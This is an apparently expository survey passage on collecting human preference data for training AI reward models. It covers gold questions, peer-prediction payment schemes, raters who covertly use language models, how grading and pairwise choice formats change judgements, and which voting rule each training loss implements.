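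Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold question for preference data must have a clear answer, because if careful people split evenly on a pair, a rater's choice doesn't show whether she thought about it. It must also look like the other questions, or raters will be careful only when they spot a gold question. They therefore use the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six preference datasets, when they took the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence, the model's preference matched the recorded one more than 90% of the time.

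They tested this with 90 raters on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Each rater saw nine pairs of responses and was asked to choose the safer response in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and raters who got both right received a bonus of half their base pay. For 45 of the raters, the gold questions were ordinary pairs on which the reward model was almost certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows raters' accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

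| Type of gold question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying careful raters. This is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only four points, or about a third of one question per rater, which chance could explain in groups this small. Both groups also received the same pay, so the experiment tests whether gold questions detect carelessness, not whether the bonus reduces it. Safety is an unusually favourable subject, because the researchers could find pairs where nearly everyone should agree.

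Where tastes differ, even well-chosen gold questions penalise some careful raters. If a careful rater has a 90% chance of giving the expected answer to each of ten gold questions, she gets all ten right only 35% of the time. A rule that cancels the bonus after one miss, like the one for approval ballots, would usually leave her without a bonus. It would be safest for her to guess what most people prefer, even though the payment is meant to encourage her to report her own view.

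### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can also have an expert check a sample of each rater's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works poorly for preferences. Suppose that in each pair, 70% of people prefer the same response. A careful rater and a careful expert, each judging for themselves, agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of pairs. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the expert on 50%. The expert needs a large sample to tell a careful rater from a random one, and a larger sample to catch a rater who clicks at random only some of the time.

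Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four preference datasets they studied, a reliable check would take about 100 to 500 samples per rater, even with the best possible test. If each rater produced 1,000 judgements a week and the developer checked her weekly, an expert would have to repeat between a tenth and a half of her work. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer samples were enough.

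The researchers suggest showing each rater some pairs twice. A careful rater should usually repeat her choice, even if her tastes are unusual, while a random clicker repeats hers half the time. If careful raters repeat their choices 95% of the time, the gap between them and random clickers is 45 percentage points instead of eight. Repeated pairs therefore work better for questions of taste than comparison with an expert does.

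However, the calculation assumes that careless raters click at random. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one will be perfectly consistent, so tying pay to consistency would reward that shortcut. Removing inconsistent raters can also bias the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in a particular direction, and that filtering out the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those raters may have been careful people with no settled opinion on the question, in which case no payment rule could get them to report one.

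Gold questions and repeats don't suit a chatbot's ordinary users because, as Cai and Li point out, users write their own prompts and a company can't make them judge the same pair again.

### Paying for agreement with other raters

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how her answers relate to those of other raters, so the requester doesn't need to know the correct answers. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two raters whenever they give the same answer. When one answer is common, this can pay raters more for always giving that answer than for judging carefully. Suppose 90% of responses are acceptable and careful raters judge each one correctly 80% of the time. A careful rater approves 74% of responses and agrees with another careful rater on 68%. If she approves everything without reading, she agrees with her careful peer on 74%. If both approve everything, they always agree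 and earn the maximum.

Researchers have developed several remedies since Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang et al., 2025) builds on one of them, correlated agreement, which works as follows for yes-or-no questions.

1. Pick a question that both raters answered, and add a point if their answers match.
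2. Pick a different question that the peer answered, and subtract a point if the peer's answer to it matches the first rater's answer to the original question.
3. Average the result over many such draws.

The subtraction removes agreement that would occur anyway because one answer is common. In the example, two careful raters agree on 68% of shared questions and 61.5% of mismatched ones, so they score 0.065. A rater who approves everything agrees with her careful peer 74% of the time in both cases and scores zero. Two raters who both approve everything also score zero.

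In Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, raters give their own answers and predict how others will answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this method and output agreement as ways to pay for human feedback when nobody can immediately check the answer.

All these schemes need careful raters' answers to be related in a suitable way, and conflicting tastes can break that condition. Suppose again that 70 raters always prefer the concise response and 30 always prefer the detailed one, with the concise response appearing on the left half the time. A majority rater picks the same side as a randomly chosen peer on 70% of shared pairs and 50% of mismatched ones, so her score under correlated agreement is 0.20. A minority rater scores −0.20 if she is honest and 0.20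 if she pretends to prefer concise responses, so she is still under pressure to conform even though the scheme doesn't use a known answer.

Peer prediction also fails if raters share a shortcut. If two raters always choose the longer response, and that response is on the left half the time, they agree on every shared pair but on only half of the mismatched ones. They therefore score 0.50, more than careful raters are likely to get, and no one can tell from their answers that they looked only at length.

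### What pay does to quality

Paying more doesn't necessarily produce better work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts varied the pay for tasks on Mechanical Turk and found that higher pay led workers to do more tasks but didn't make them more accurate. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

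Tying pay to performance is more promising, but only for some tasks. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins, Suri and Vaughan, 2015) reports randomised experiments on the same platform. Bonuses for good work improved quality only on tasks where more effort could produce a better answer, and only when the bonus was large enough to notice. A bonus could therefore lead raters to check a response's facts or read a long answer to the end, but it is less likely to improve a judgement between two short replies that differ only in tone.

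A third Mechanical Turk experiment is directly relevant to peer prediction. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for workers who answered questions about the content of websites. Workers answered more accurately when the scheme combined payment with a request to think about how their peers would respond. Most of the other incentives had weak effects. But the questions had correct answers, so thinking about others could help workers find them. On a question of taste, the same request could lead raters to report other people's preferences instead of their own.

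The form of the bonus also matters, at least in theory. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a quality check with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculate how far each falls short of what the developer could achieve by observing effort directly. Checking four times as many items cuts this shortfall to a little under half its size with the fixed bonus, and to about a quarter with steadily rising pay. The fixed bonus improves more slowly because a more precise check lets raters aim just above the pass mark and save the rest of their effort. The model assumes that raters know how their effort affects their pay and choose it accordingly, which is a lot to expect of someone doing a short task.

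### Raters who use AI without saying so

Raters can now save effort by having a language model fill in the ballot for them. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from tasks where people write text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models at least once. For the share of workers who use them, Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% used language models to produce text, and another study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions.

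Of the 44 researchers, 31 had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks, and had still found AI-written answers. The most common clues were a recognisable writing style and unusually fast completion. A ballot has no writing style, so a developer who collects approvals, grades or choices must rely mainly on timing. None of these figures measures AI use in preference rating, which could be rarer, because clicking is already quick, or more common, because it is harder to detect.

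Gold questions are a weak defence against raters who copy a language model's answers, because a model can follow an instruction to select the second response and will answer many factual questions correctly. The gold questions that Liu, Cai and colleagues used were pairs on which a reward model was almost certain, so a rater who copied a good model's choices would probably have passed and collected the bonus. The developer may not mind copied answers to factual questions if they are right, but on questions of taste it is paying for a person's preference and getting a model's instead.

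Unmodified peer prediction does worse still, because raters who copy the same model agree with each other more than careful people do. Zhang, Pang and colleagues deal with this by having the developer put the same questions to a language model. Their method works like correlated agreement, except that the mismatched question must be one that the developer's model answered the same way. If the model chose the left response on both questions, a rater who copies it exactly chose left too. Her peer's answers to the two questions are equally likely to match hers on average, so she scores about zero. Careful raters still score above zero if they agree in ways that the model's answers don't predict.

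The researchers tested this on 10,461 pairwise comparisons, each judged by four people. They replaced some of the raters with three kinds of simulated rater, up to 20% for each kind. One kind copied GPT-4, one answered at random, and one nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how well each method separated the simulated raters from the original ones, measured by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

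| Method | Average AUROC | AUROC exceeded in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correlated agreement, given the model's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The new method beat ordinary correlated agreement by an average of only one or two hundredths on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments. It seems to help most with preferences, where people agree less and copied answers are harder to tell from honest ones.

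The simulated cheats were easy to catch in one respect, because the developer used the same model they did. When Zhang, Pang and colleagues compared answers from different models, they often found more agreement left over, which would let some copied answers earn a positive score. Raters could also form an opinion first and then adjust it using a model's answer, and the researchers acknowledge that catching this may require checking many answers directly. They tested GPT-4 and older or smaller models. A newer model that predicts human preferences more closely would leave less for the method to detect.

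The scores aren't reliable enough to decide an individual's pay. Some of the original raters scored below the average for the simulated cheats. They may have been careless, had difficult questions or perhaps used AI themselves. A developer could more safely use a low score as a reason to check a rater's work.

Letting raters use AI openly removes the deception, but the AI still affects the data. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes of recorded conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't speed up the people who received them, but their labels moved towards the model's. A developer who used those labels to test the same model would overestimate its accuracy.

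## How the answer format changes judgements of AI outputs

Even honest and careful raters may judge the same two responses differently depending on whether they grade them or choose between them. This effect is hard to measure because answers also vary for other reasons. If one group grades and another chooses, some of the disagreement comes from differences between the people rather than the format. Even a single rater who judges the same pair twice in the same format will sometimes change her mind. A fair test has to show that answers differ more between two formats than between repeated uses of one format.

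### Grades against choices

The best-known comparison is an early one, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which collected five responses from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, to each of about 5,200 instructions. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk graded single responses from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared pairs of responses and chose the better one or "equal". OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo judged a much larger set in both formats. The researchers turned the grades into choices (a 5 beats a 4) and checked whether the two formats produced the same result for each pair.

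The two answer formats produced different verdicts on 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper's introduction swaps these two percentages, but its tables support the version given here. The tables also separate opposite verdicts from cases where only one format produced a tie.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
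| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in grades only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in choices only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 67% | 62% |

When people's judgements differed between the two formats, they picked opposite winners about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, they called a tie in one format and picked a winner in the other. When they picked a winner in both formats, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

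The last row shows how often the verdicts would differ if the two formats were unrelated but each kept its own share of ties and wins. The observed 59% is not far below this 67%, so the result looks worse than the headline figure suggests.

Rounding probably created some of the ties. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers averaged three people's grades and rounded the result to a whole number. If they did the same here, a response graded 4, 5 and 5 would tie with one graded 5, 5 and 6, since both averages round to 5. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties in the choice format came instead from the order of the responses. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed, which made 47% of its verdicts ties.

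Some of the human disagreement between formats may come from having different raters. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others in the same format, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Between formats, the verdicts matched in 40.6% of cases and only one side said "equal" in 45.0%, which gives 63.1% under the same scoring, where chance would give 56%. People who graded and people who chose therefore agreed about as well as people who all chose, so the 59% disagreement between formats can't be attributed to format alone. Format could still matter, because each format's verdict pooled three raters, and pooled verdicts should be steadier than one person's.

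In a third format in the same study, raters graded both responses in a pair side by side from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, these grades ordered the responses differently from grades collected separately. Both sets of grades used the same scale, so the disagreement between formats isn't limited to grades versus choices. Seeing the responses together may have changed the grades, or the grades may just be noisy. We can't tell which without a second round of separate grading.

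Bansal and colleagues think that raters attend to different qualities when choosing between responses than when grading them. In one of their examples, raters who chose between two responses preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while those who graded them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Their abstract describes the opposite case, in which density helped a response's grade. These examples show that raters gave different reasons, but not that the format shifts their judgements in a consistent direction.

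A change of rater can't be the explanation for GPT-3.5-Turbo, since the same model made both sets of judgements. It gave most responses a 5 or a 6, which left many pairs tied. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found similar bunching when newer models scored political texts from 1 to 9. One model gave most campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Scores fitted to the models' pairwise choices matched human judgements better than these raw scores did.

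However, the researchers improved the scores without changing the question. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so they averaged the nine scores, weighting each by its probability. A model that puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7 then gives a text 6.4 instead of 6. These averages did at least as well as the pairwise choices, even though the human reference scores came from pairwise choices. Part of the apparent weakness of grades from AI raters therefore comes from keeping only the most likely number.

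### Choosing in one format and evaluating in the other

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's grades and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 553 new instructions. People compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both grades and choices. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate, with ties counting as half a win.

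| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose | Gain when people graded |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The researchers conclude that evaluating in a given format favours the system trained in it. The first column supports this, with a lead of 5.9 points for the model trained on choices. The lead of 0.7 points in the second column barely supports it, because with 553 instructions a win rate has a standard error of up to two points. The data show only that an advantage visible in choices disappeared in grades.

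Ties can produce that result without any change in what raters value. If half of all comparisons are ties and a system wins 60% of the others, its win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator and with other training methods, so the result is less likely to be a fluke, but ties could still explain it. Their grade-trained reward model may also have been the weaker one because it learned from scores that were mostly 5s and 6s.

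### The same experts in both formats

A cleaner test keeps the raters fixed. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with Chinese paintings, not AI outputs. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three genres, judged 50 paintings per genre on five dimensions, such as composition and coloration. They first graded every painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings at hand to illustrate the grades. After a two-day break they compared 612 pairs per genre, half of all the possible pairs, and could declare a tie. (Zhao and colleagues cite the earlier study as if its raters had also used both formats, but it had separate groups.)

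| | Choices | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the ranking of 50 paintings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Agreement on individual pairs (Fleiss's κ) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

Kendall's W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It favors choices here, because each expert's ranking from choices uses about 24 comparisons per painting, while the ranking from grades uses only one grade per painting. The other two rows are fairer because they convert each expert's grades into judgements on the same 612 pairs, and choices still score higher. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration, which fits the idea that comparison helps most where a grade is hardest to define.

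Part of the gap comes from the short scale. An expert who sorts 50 paintings into five grades must tie at least 18% of all pairs, and different experts will tie different pairs. The experts also always made the choices second, when they already knew the paintings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have had an effect.

Grading took about 28 minutes per expert, or about 7 expert-hours in total, while comparing took more than seven hours per expert, or about 108 in total. The ranking from three experts' grades had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' grades. The ranking from one expert's choices had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' choices. Three people grading for under an hour and a half in total thus came closer to their panel's ranking than one person comparing for seven hours. These correlations have different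 targets, so they don't show which ranking is better, but the format with higher agreement isn't necessarily the better choice for a developer with a fixed budget.

Unlike the grades, the choices also couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting, or whether either was any good. Experts compared paintings only within a genre, so adding a point to every landscape's score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. Likewise, training a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt gives it no information about how responses to different prompts compare.

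Zhao and colleagues used a few graded paintings as anchors to put the choices on a five-point scale. For each genre and dimension, they took up to two paintings at each of the grades 2, 3 and 4, picking those on which the experts' grades agreed most. They kept the scores of these paintings near their grades and let the choices determine the order of the rest. Two methods of turning choices into scores then gave results that differed by an average of 0.157 points, compared with 0.282 without the anchors. So a developer may need grades for only a small share of the items to put choices on a meaningful scale. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether this works as well for AI responses, which vary far more than paintings of one genre.

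### Reward models trained on grades and on preferences

HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, collected both grades and pairwise preferences for AI responses and trained reward models on each format. Raters saw a prompt with two responses, graded each response on five attributes, including helpfulness, and then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could declare neither response valid, but they could not call the two equal.

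Helpfulness grades and stated preferences matched much more closely than in the Mechanical Turk study. The correlation between the difference in grades and the strength of preference was 0.90. When raters on balance thought one response much better, its helpfulness grade was usually three or four points higher. About 20% of pairs were tied in one format but not the other, compared with 45% for human raters in the 2023 study. But these raters saw both responses together and graded them just before stating a preference, so they had good reason to keep their answers consistent. Both sets of figures also exclude outlying raters. The correlation is probably higher than it would be if one group had graded the responses and another had stated preferences.

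Wang and colleagues left out the tie option so that raters had to choose a side. Of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades, 45.5% still had an overall preference for one response, which they take as evidence that preferences capture finer distinctions than a five-point scale. That is plausible, but random choices could produce much of this result. If three raters who see no difference each pick one of the two "slightly better" options at random, all three will agree a quarter of the time. When there are more than three raters, the outlier filter makes agreement even more likely.

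The reward models had the same base model, prompts and responses. The table gives their scores on RewardBench.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness grades | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness grades, then preferences ignoring strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness grades, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

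To account for the strength of a preference, the researchers multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" choices on the same pair. They also tried using the strength as a margin instead, which required the scores to differ by more for a stronger preference. This gave 91.5, no better than ignoring strength.

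Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the answers. The scores fit that conclusion, since grades and weighted preferences score almost the same and only preferences without strength fall behind. But RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 93 is about half a point even if every task counts equally. The 0.3-point gap between grades and weighted preferences is therefore no evidence of a difference, and the 0.7-point gain from combining them is only weak evidence that combining helps. The 1.5-point gap between grades and preferences without strength is harder to dismiss.

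These results also count against a general rule that models do better when evaluated in the format they were trained on. RewardBench consists of pairwise choices, but the model trained on grades did at least as well on it as the model trained on preferences.

More detailed questions did not improve the reward models' scores. A model trained on all five graded attributes scored 92.4, slightly below the one trained on helpfulness alone. Raters also wrote reasons for their preferences. A model that learned to write such reasons before giving a verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a model of the same type that learned only the verdict. Wang and colleagues caution that their dataset of fewer than 7,000 training pairs was small for learning from free text.

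Grades had a practical advantage that the benchmark doesn't measure. The grade-trained model usually gave scores within the original range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response below a chosen score. This doesn't work with the best preference-trained model, whose scores ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 and had meaning only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

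For their next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators how strongly they preferred one response to another, but not to grade each response. They also stopped using RewardBench, where the best models had passed 95%. They note that some of its maths problems present right and wrong answers in different layouts, and that GPT-4 supplied some of the labels. A reward model could therefore gain points by recognising a layout or imitating GPT-4, which further weakens conclusions drawn from differences of a point or less. Reward models trained on the new preferences set records on two harder benchmarks, scoring 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. These results show that preferences with strengths are enough to train a strong reward model, but they don't show whether adding grades would have helped, because nobody collected grades for comparison.

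### "Both good" and "both bad"

Depending on the instructions, a tie can mean that two responses are equally good, that they are equally bad, or that the rater can't judge them. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of multilingual responses, raters were instructed to answer "both are equal" only if they couldn't analyse the responses or if both were rubbish. If both were good, they had to pick the better one. A tie there is a bad sign for both responses, while in Bansal and colleagues' data it may well be between two good ones. A developer who pools the two datasets and treats every tie alike will combine ties that mean different things.

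Raters also vary widely in how often they use a tie option. In *HREF* (2024), trained raters with university degrees declared ties on 4.9% of pairs of model responses. Among the painting experts, rates ranged from zero to 25.7%, and experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the others. Zhao and colleagues suspect that frequent ties hid real differences in quality. This gives some support to forcing a choice, although an expert may declare more ties because she is more candid about what she can't tell apart.

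A tie can mean that both outputs are good or that both are bad, and a separate button for each removes the ambiguity. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used such buttons in over 120,000 comparisons of text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. In each comparison, one of more than 1,900 raters listened to two recordings and answered "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The interface locked that answer before showing questions about six qualities, such as expressiveness and noise, so that these questions could not influence the overall verdict.

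These four answers carry different information from the four possible approval ballots on two responses. "Both Good" corresponds to approving both and "Both Bad" to approving neither. But "Model A" may mean that only A is acceptable, that both are acceptable and A is better, or that both are poor and A is less so. Approval ballots would distinguish these three cases, but wouldn't show the preference for A in the last two.

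The extra information is also easy to lose when the ratings are combined. Anand and colleagues ranked the systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on differences between scores. Under this model, two excellent recordings and two terrible ones are equally good evidence that the systems' scores are close. A developer who wants to know that both recordings were terrible has to analyse those answers separately or train another model to predict whether a response is acceptable.

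### Best–worst choice

With more than two responses, a rater can name the worst as well as the best. If she marks A as best and D as worst out of four, her ballot shows that A beats B, C and D and that B and C both beat D. Five of the six pairs are then in order, and only B against C is missing. A plurality ballot on the same responses settles three pairs. The usual score is

(times marked best − times marked worst) / times shown.

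With three responses, this score ranks them as the Borda count does, because each ballot adds one point to the best response, subtracts one from the worst and leaves the middle one unchanged. In the 100-rater profile used earlier, A has 40 marks for best and 60 for worst, C has 35 and 40, and B has 25 and none. The scores are −0.20 for A, −0.05 for C and 0.25 for B. B, which came last on plurality ballots, wins because no rater marked it worst. With four or more responses, the two rules can differ because the best–worst score treats all the middle places alike.

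*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) directly compares best–worst choices with rating scales, though not on AI outputs. People judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, and the best–worst choices gave more reliable scores. Ratings were less reliable because one person may grade the same item differently on different days, and because people favour particular parts of the scale. Best–worst choices avoid the second problem because they don't use grades.

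People may also find it easier to pick the worst response than the best, or the reverse. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of human raters agreed more on the worst of four texts (κ = 0.62 and 0.65) than on the best (κ = 0.56 and 0.51). The researchers think this reflects their particular texts. For AI responses, it would depend on which ones are being compared. If one of four responses contains an obvious error, raters should find it easily, but if all four are polished, there may be no clear worst.

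Like pairwise choices and rankings, best–worst ballots don't record whether any response is acceptable. A rater must mark a worst response even if all four are excellent. With little extra effort, a developer could add one question, such as whether the best response is good enough to send.

### Time and cost per judgement

Researchers seldom report time and cost for two formats side by side. The next table lists the available figures, some calculated from totals. Agreement figures are comparable only within a study, because each study used its own measure.

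| Study | Format | Time or cost per judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Grade | 0.6 cents | – |
| Bansal and colleagues (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Pair, in both orders | 1.3 cents | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Grades on five dimensions | 34 seconds | 0.306 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Choices on five dimensions | 42 seconds | 0.373 |
| *HREF* | Pair with tie option | 180 seconds, about 80 cents | – |
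| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness grade | – | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Strength of preference | – | 0.843 |

(The HelpSteer figures are from after the removal of outlying raters, and for preferences from before the further removal of pairs that averaged zero.)

In the painting study, a single choice took only slightly longer than a single grade, so most of the difference in total time comes from the number of judgements. Five responses need five grades, but comparing every pair needs ten choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices cost $600 and its grades $150, mainly because there were nearly twice as many pairs as single responses and the researchers ran each pair twice, once in each order. Developers can reduce the number of judgements by comparing only some of the pairs or by using ballots that cover several responses at once.

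The content being judged affects rating time more than the answer format does. Raters in *HREF* spent about three minutes on each pair of model responses, roughly four times as long as the experts took to compare two paintings on five dimensions. If reading takes up most of that time, a developer saves little time by simplifying the question and gains more by asking for a fuller answer about responses the rater has already read. Ziegler and colleagues showed four options instead of two for the same reason.

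### Approval ballots on three or more responses

None of these comparisons includes a true approval ballot on three or more AI responses. Chua and colleagues did collect such ballots from their 20 Malaysian participants, and the results show that raters will often approve more than one response. But the results don't show whether approval ballots are quicker than grades, lead to more agreement among raters, or teach a reward model more. There seems to be no published experiment that compares approval with another format on the same set of three or more AI responses, although one could easily have been missed in a paper on another subject.

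Training methods for larger ballots are more developed. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) derive training objectives for ballots on which raters pick the single best response from a set or list their top few in order. They report better results than established pairwise methods on three language models. The objectives use maximum likelihood, which requires a formula for the probability of each possible ballot. One formula is the extension of Bradley–Terry that Ziegler and colleagues used for best-of-four choices, and the other builds on a version of the Mallows model.

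An approval ballot doesn't fit these objectives directly, because its marks have no order and the formula would also have to account for where each rater sets her threshold. A developer could avoid the problem by treating each mark as a separate yes-or-no answer, but would then need to assume that a rater's threshold doesn't shift with the quality of the other responses on the screen. Bansal and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt this assumption, since grades collected in pairs often ranked responses differently from grades collected one at a time. An experiment could test the assumption by showing the same response to some raters among strong responses and to others among weak ones, then comparing the share of each group that approves it.

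## Which voting rule each training loss applies

Training a reward model on ballots is a way of counting them, and the loss determines the counting rule. To find the rule behind a loss, suppose that every rater has judged every response to a prompt and that training can set each response's score independently. The scores with the lowest average loss then depend only on the ballots. A real reward model scores all responses with a single function, which can change the result.

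### Choices, thumbs and grades

For a best-of-k choice, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen response's predicted share, which is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all k responses, where r is a response's score. If every rater chooses from the same set, the slope of the average loss with respect to a response's score is its predicted share of the choices minus its actual share. Every slope is zero at the minimum, so the predicted shares match the actual ones, and the response with the most first choices has the highest score, as in plurality voting.

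With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the model predicts that a rater will approve a response with score r with probability 1/(1 + e^(−r)). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded rating, and its slope is again the predicted share minus the actual one. If a share *a* of raters approve a response, the score that minimizes the loss is log(*a*/(1 − *a*)). This score rises with *a*, so ranking responses by score orders them by the share of raters who approve.

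When raters give grades, a developer can train the score to predict them. Squared error is lowest when the score equals the mean grade, and absolute error is lowest when it equals the median. Raising the score slightly increases the absolute error on every grade below it and reduces the error on every grade above it by the same amount, so the total is lowest when as many grades lie above the score as below. The choice of loss can change which response wins. In the earlier example with five raters, Q scores higher under squared error, but P scores higher under absolute error.

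The next table applies these losses, and the two pairwise methods explained below, to the 100-rater profile.

| Loss and data | What the scores rank by | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss, best of three | First-choice share | 40% | 25% | 35% | A |
| Logistic loss, thumbs up at grade 3 or more | Approval share | 40% | 100% | 35% | B |
| Logistic loss, thumbs up at grade 4 or more | Approval share | 40% | 25% | 35% | A |
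| Squared error, grades | Mean | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.25 | B |
| Absolute error, grades | Median | 0 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Bradley–Terry loss, every rater's choices | Average share of pairwise wins | 40% | 62.5% | 47.5% | B |
| Bradley–Terry loss, majority labels | Pairwise contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |

When all raters approve B, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) has no finite value, and B's score keeps rising as training continues. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty for large scores.

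### The Bradley–Terry loss and the Borda count

On a single pair, the Bradley–Terry loss gives the higher score to the response the majority chose. With three or more responses, it ranks them by Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research.

Suppose raters compare every pair equally often. Let W(y) be the average share of raters who prefer response y to each response z on the list, counting y against itself as half a win. This doesn't change the order of the Borda scores. The slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to y's average predicted share of wins minus W(y). At the minimum the slope is zero, so

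W(y) = average over all z of 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every response because each response is compared with the same list. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward score. A small penalty on large scores doesn't change the order, because it only adds another term that increases with r(y).

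Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. The equation also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent in their setting.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, so A is the Condorcet winner but B wins the Borda count. With C's score fixed at zero, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model then predicts that 42% of raters will choose A over B, when 60% do. It makes this error because all raters prefer B to C, and fitting that result requires a high score for B.

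The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, this stage multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. At β = 10, B's lead of 0.3 multiplies its odds against A by about 20.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train on the result. A response's share of wins then becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by majority. The proof still applies, so the scores now rank responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A has the highest score. The raters and their preferences are the same as before, but A now wins instead of B. (A finite solution again needs a small penalty.)

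Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend majority labels in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* because Copeland's rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. They also use the result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda count can miss such a winner. Usually at most one rater labels each pair, so that rater's label is already the majority label, and ordinary training applies Copeland's rule to the labels.

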